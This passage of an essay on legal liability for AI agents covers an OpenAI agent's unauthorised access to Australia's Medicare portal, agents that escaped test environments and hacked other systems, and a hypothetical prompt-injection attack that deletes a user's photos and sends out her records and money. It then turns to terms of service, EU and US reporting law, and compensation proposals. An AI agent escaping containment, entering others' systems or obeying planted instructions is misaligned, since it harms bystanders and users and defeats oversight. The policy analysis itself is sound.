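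Australians learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not email Services Australia for the first 83 of those days, so the agency had no warning of a flaw in its portal that a criminal could also have found. In the remaining 14 days, Services Australia could have checked its inbox faster, and the news moved slowly through the government.

The direct harm appears to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact relatively minor because the data consisted of aggregate statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also quotes his assurance that the system had not been "in any way compromised". That assurance is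 hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, where the company reported that its agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Australia set up a taskforce whose work includes deciding whether the breach was illegal. OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian taskforce to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

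### What developers owe people they can't ask

The bystanders in these cases could not consent to the tests, withdraw from them or influence them. A developer can't ask everyone with a website for permission, so it can't meet most of van de Poel's conditions for respecting people's autonomy. It can still contain the agents, tell people quickly when containment fails, and pay for the damage.

Developers have acted most on containment, partly by delaying their own work. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for outside testers. Tests should run without internet access by default, testers should confirm that each task is solvable, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI delayed some of its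 training and tightened its controls.

These measures shift some of the burden back to the developer, which now loses research time to protect outsiders. The bystanders still face their own costs. In their first announcements, both companies described working with the affected organisations on repairs, but neither mentioned paying for staff time, investigators or rebuilt machines.

Prompt notice would be a very small burden on the developer, yet Anthropic's new practices set no deadline for it. OpenAI's bounty rules require outside researchers to report immediately if they come across other people's data. But after learning that its own agent had taken non-public data, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to give notice. If it had taken three days, as Anthropic did in July, it would have warned Services Australia by August 15.

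## What do contracts and laws require of the developer?

Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI that entitled it to be notified promptly or paid. ChatGPT's users do have a contract, but OpenAI writes it and, like its competitors, uses it largely to make users bear losses.

### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for people outside Europe and the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) all offer the service "as is", with no warranty of its quality. All three also cap the company's liability at the greater of a fixed sum and the customer's recent fees.

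| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 8, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Cap | $100 or six months' fees | $100 or 12 months' fees | $200 or 12 months' fees |
| Cap for someone paying $20 a month | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| Who must cover the developer's costs if an outsider sues over their use | Consumers and businesses | Businesses only | Businesses only |

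A customer who pays $20 a month and loses $3,000 to a hijacked agent would recover at most 4% to 8% of the loss. Anthropic could argue that it owes nothing, because its terms exclude even direct damages before setting the cap. All these limits apply only as far as local law allows, and Google's don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The last row of the table could matter more than the caps. Suppose a consumer's agent damages a stranger's website and the stranger sues Anthropic. Under the contract's wording, Anthropic could pass the cost on to the consumer, though some courts might refuse to enforce this.

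OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, offer previews "as-is" to "allow testing and evaluation", with no warranty that the user's content will be secure. This comes fairly close to telling customers that they are testers, but few of them will open the document. Google handles this better for business customers. An April version of its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) generally barred them from using previews for real work.

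OpenAI also makes users responsible for supervising agents, for what agents do and share on users' behalf, and for any purchases agents make. *Beta Services Offered As-Is*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, dates these rules to late September 2026. Anthropic makes users responsible for all of Claude's actions. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, which compares the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April, found that all four leave these risks with the user, and that paying for a better plan makes no real difference.

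Holding users responsible is reasonable when they tell an agent to buy the wrong thing, but much less so when a stranger hijacks the agent, because the user may have no way to notice. Cautious customers also cannot easily test an agent before trusting it with their mail, because Google forbids prompt injection outside its own testing programmes.

### An injured user in Europe

For some kinds of damage, European law will soon override these contracts. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and no contract can exclude or limit that liability. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched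 on December 9 itself under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Suppose Marie, who lives in Lyon, uses a browser agent that a developer launches in January 2027. A stranger plants an instruction on a web page. The agent follows it, deleting Marie's family photos and sending the stranger her medical records and €3,000.

Marie can claim for the photos, because the directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of restoring it. If she can restore them from a backup for free, she has no material loss to claim. She can't claim under the directive for the medical records, because a privacy breach alone doesn't count, though she may have a claim under data protection law. She also can't claim the €3,000 under the directive, because it is a purely financial loss. To recover that money, she would have to rely on her contract, national law about fault, or her bank. ActuIA's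 *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from AI agents with the customer, so her bank may not help.

The directive therefore helps Marie with the photos but not with the money, even though the money's value is easier to prove. It would not help with the photos if she had also used them for work, because it excludes files used both at home and for work. It does cover a laptop used for both. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the adopted text with its explanatory recitals, says the rule on data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

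#### What Marie must prove

Marie has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

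The hardest question will be whether the agent was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The developer could argue that no agent resists every attack, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned, so nobody is entitled to expect one that does. Marie could reply that the public expects a product sold for handling email and payments not to follow strangers' instructions. The developer can't rely on warnings alone, because they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. It isn't clear whether a court would call an agent defective if 0.3% of expert attacks on it succeeded, or where between 0.3% and 11.2% it would set the threshold.

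The developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. It could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This would be hard to prove for indirect prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years, but easier for a completely new kind of attack. The court can also reduce Marie's compensation if she was careless, for instance by ignoring an update that would have prevented the attack.

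If a small firm sells the agent under its own name but the agent runs on another company's model, Marie can sue the firm for a defect in either the agent or the model. If the firm is bankrupt, she can sue the model's developer, but she has to show that the model itself was defective. Marie can work out whom to sue much more easily than a researcher can work out which company should fix the flaw.

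The old rules continue to apply to products already on sale, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might count as a substantial modification, though a developer that had planned for regular replacements could argue that it foresaw the change.

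#### The same user elsewhere

If Marie lived in Los Angeles and used ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms would require her to take her claim to arbitration unless she had opted out within 30 days or used a small claims court. The terms also ban class actions. If a flaw cost 10,000 users $200 each, they would lose $2 million in total, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $200. If the same lawyers represented them all and filed the claims within 90 days of each other, OpenAI's terms would group the claims into batches of up to 50, so there would be at least 200 separate proceedings.

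OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are much better for consumers. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, sets no cap on consumers' claims and lets them sue in their local courts. But the $100 cap still applies to anyone using ChatGPT for business, which would include a self-employed translator.

### An injured outside organisation

Suppose an unreleased agent breaks into the servers of a small company in Berlin during a developer's test in California. It copies some customer records and deletes others, and the company spends €80,000 on investigators and repairs.

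Only natural persons can claim under the new directive, so the company can't. One of its customers might try if the agent had deleted her private photos, but the developer could answer that it had never put the agent on the market or into service in the European Union. People are therefore better protected against a finished product than against an unreleased one with weaker safeguards.

The company never accepted the developer's terms, so the caps don't bind it. It can sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to take reasonable precautions. Evidence that the developer had ignored earlier warnings would help. However, many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the developer may argue that an outside partner built the faulty test environment. The company could also bring a claim under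 American computer crime law, but it would have to show that the access was intentional, which is difficult if the developer believed the agent was in a closed simulation.

The company also has to know that the break-in happened and who was responsible. Under European data protection law, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities after it discovers a breach of personal data. But the developer whose agent caused the breach has no equally clear duty to tell the company.

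### Duties to report and test

Newer laws do require developers to report some incidents, but mainly to governments.

| Law | Applies from | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 11, 2026 | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, full notice in 72 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
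| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must also send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national security response team and usually to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but the Berlin company is not a user. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the reporting rules also cover products already on the market, although most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027.

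Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers software people install, including browser extensions, but usually not a service they use only through a website. The Act therefore probably covers Claude in Chrome but probably not a chatbot on an ordinary web page, even if both use the same model.

Reporting is also required only if someone has maliciously exploited the flaw. According to the compliance company Sorena, the Commission's guidance exempts flaws found in good-faith testing or through a bug bounty unless there is reliable evidence of malicious use. Microsoft reported no such evidence for EchoLeak, so a flaw like that would not need reporting today. The unauthorised Cline update looks much more like what the law was written to cover.

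The deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard notes that this can happen through a customer's complaint or a news story. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, so a developer that rarely checks its logs will have less to report than one that checks them every day.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to document the results. Developers can do this testing themselves. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The theft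 of medical records might qualify as a breach of those laws, but an agent that wastes a week of a company's time probably would not count as a serious incident.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) describes delays that apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to these models.

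#### California and New York

California's law applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must publish their safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

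The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it would probably be reportable only if it involved deception of that kind. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but victims don't get the money and can't sue under the law.

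New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million.

### The official investigations

Existing law also lets the US Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises an agent as secure can't always rely on a disclaimer deep in its terms. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

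Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the AI Act.

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a test that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory to gather data. A developer could make a serious argument that the exclusion still applies because it meant to run a closed test and the agent escaped by accident.

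Under this reading, a developer that openly tested an agent on real websites would, oddly, have more duties than one that did so through carelessness. Even then, the exemption ends once a model is on the market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, so OpenAI would also have to explain why that counted as research or testing of the model.

### Proposals to move more of the cost

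The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused harm. It would have helped the firm in Berlin, because companies as well as individuals could have used it. In the interview programme *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the directive. A Green member argued for it by saying that "we never call" an exploding phone charger innovative.

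The easiest change would be to require developers to notify outside organisations whose systems their agent had entered without permission. A law could give them 72 hours to do so. They often won't know all the facts by then, but the Cyber Resilience Act already deals with this by requiring a short warning first and a full report later.

A compensation fund could pay victims who can't identify the responsible party or can't sue it successfully. The new product liability directive already lets countries set up such schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund for AI incidents would have to cover organisations as well as individuals. If every developer paid the same levy, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

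**Compulsory insurance** could reward careful developers with lower premiums. But insurers prefer losses that happen independently, like house fires in different cities, and one flaw in a popular agent could produce thousands of claims at once. Attacks often work on several developers' models, so an insurer couldn't spread the risk just by covering more developers. Insurers might respond with low coverage limits or broad exclusions. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 9, 2030.

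Outside testing before wide release would find some flaws before anyone needed compensation. But few testers are as good as the UK AI Security Institute's, and compulsory testing could delay every release while developers waited for a good tester. Testers would also need strict rules, since some of this year's incidents happened in testers' environments.

#### Would liability do more harm than good?

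The main objection to greater liability is that it would delay useful products. In the earlier example of skipped testing, early release saved the developer $2 million and cost users $5 million, but brought them $4 million in benefits. If the developer had to pay for all the losses, it would release early only if it could collect more than $3 million of the $4 million benefit through sales. Otherwise it would wait, and the developer and users together would be $1 million worse off.

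This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify a $100 cap. With a cap that low, the developer would also release early when users' losses were $50 million. The example also assumes that the developer knows how large the losses will be, and developers would have more reason to find out if they had to pay for more of them.

Liability may also discourage disclosure. Anthropic published the 11.2% attack success rate for its browser agent, and an injured user could now show that figure to a court. A competitor that published nothing would look safer and give claimants less evidence. The directive reduces this advantage because a court can order a developer to disclose its test results, though this doesn't help claimants if no tests were run.

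Lawmakers could therefore require the tests and protect developers who report problems. The Cyber Resilience Act already offers modest protection, since notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. Under a similar rule for warnings to outsiders, a developer could write to an injured organisation without the letter being treated as an admission of fault, and the organisation could still sue over the harm itself.
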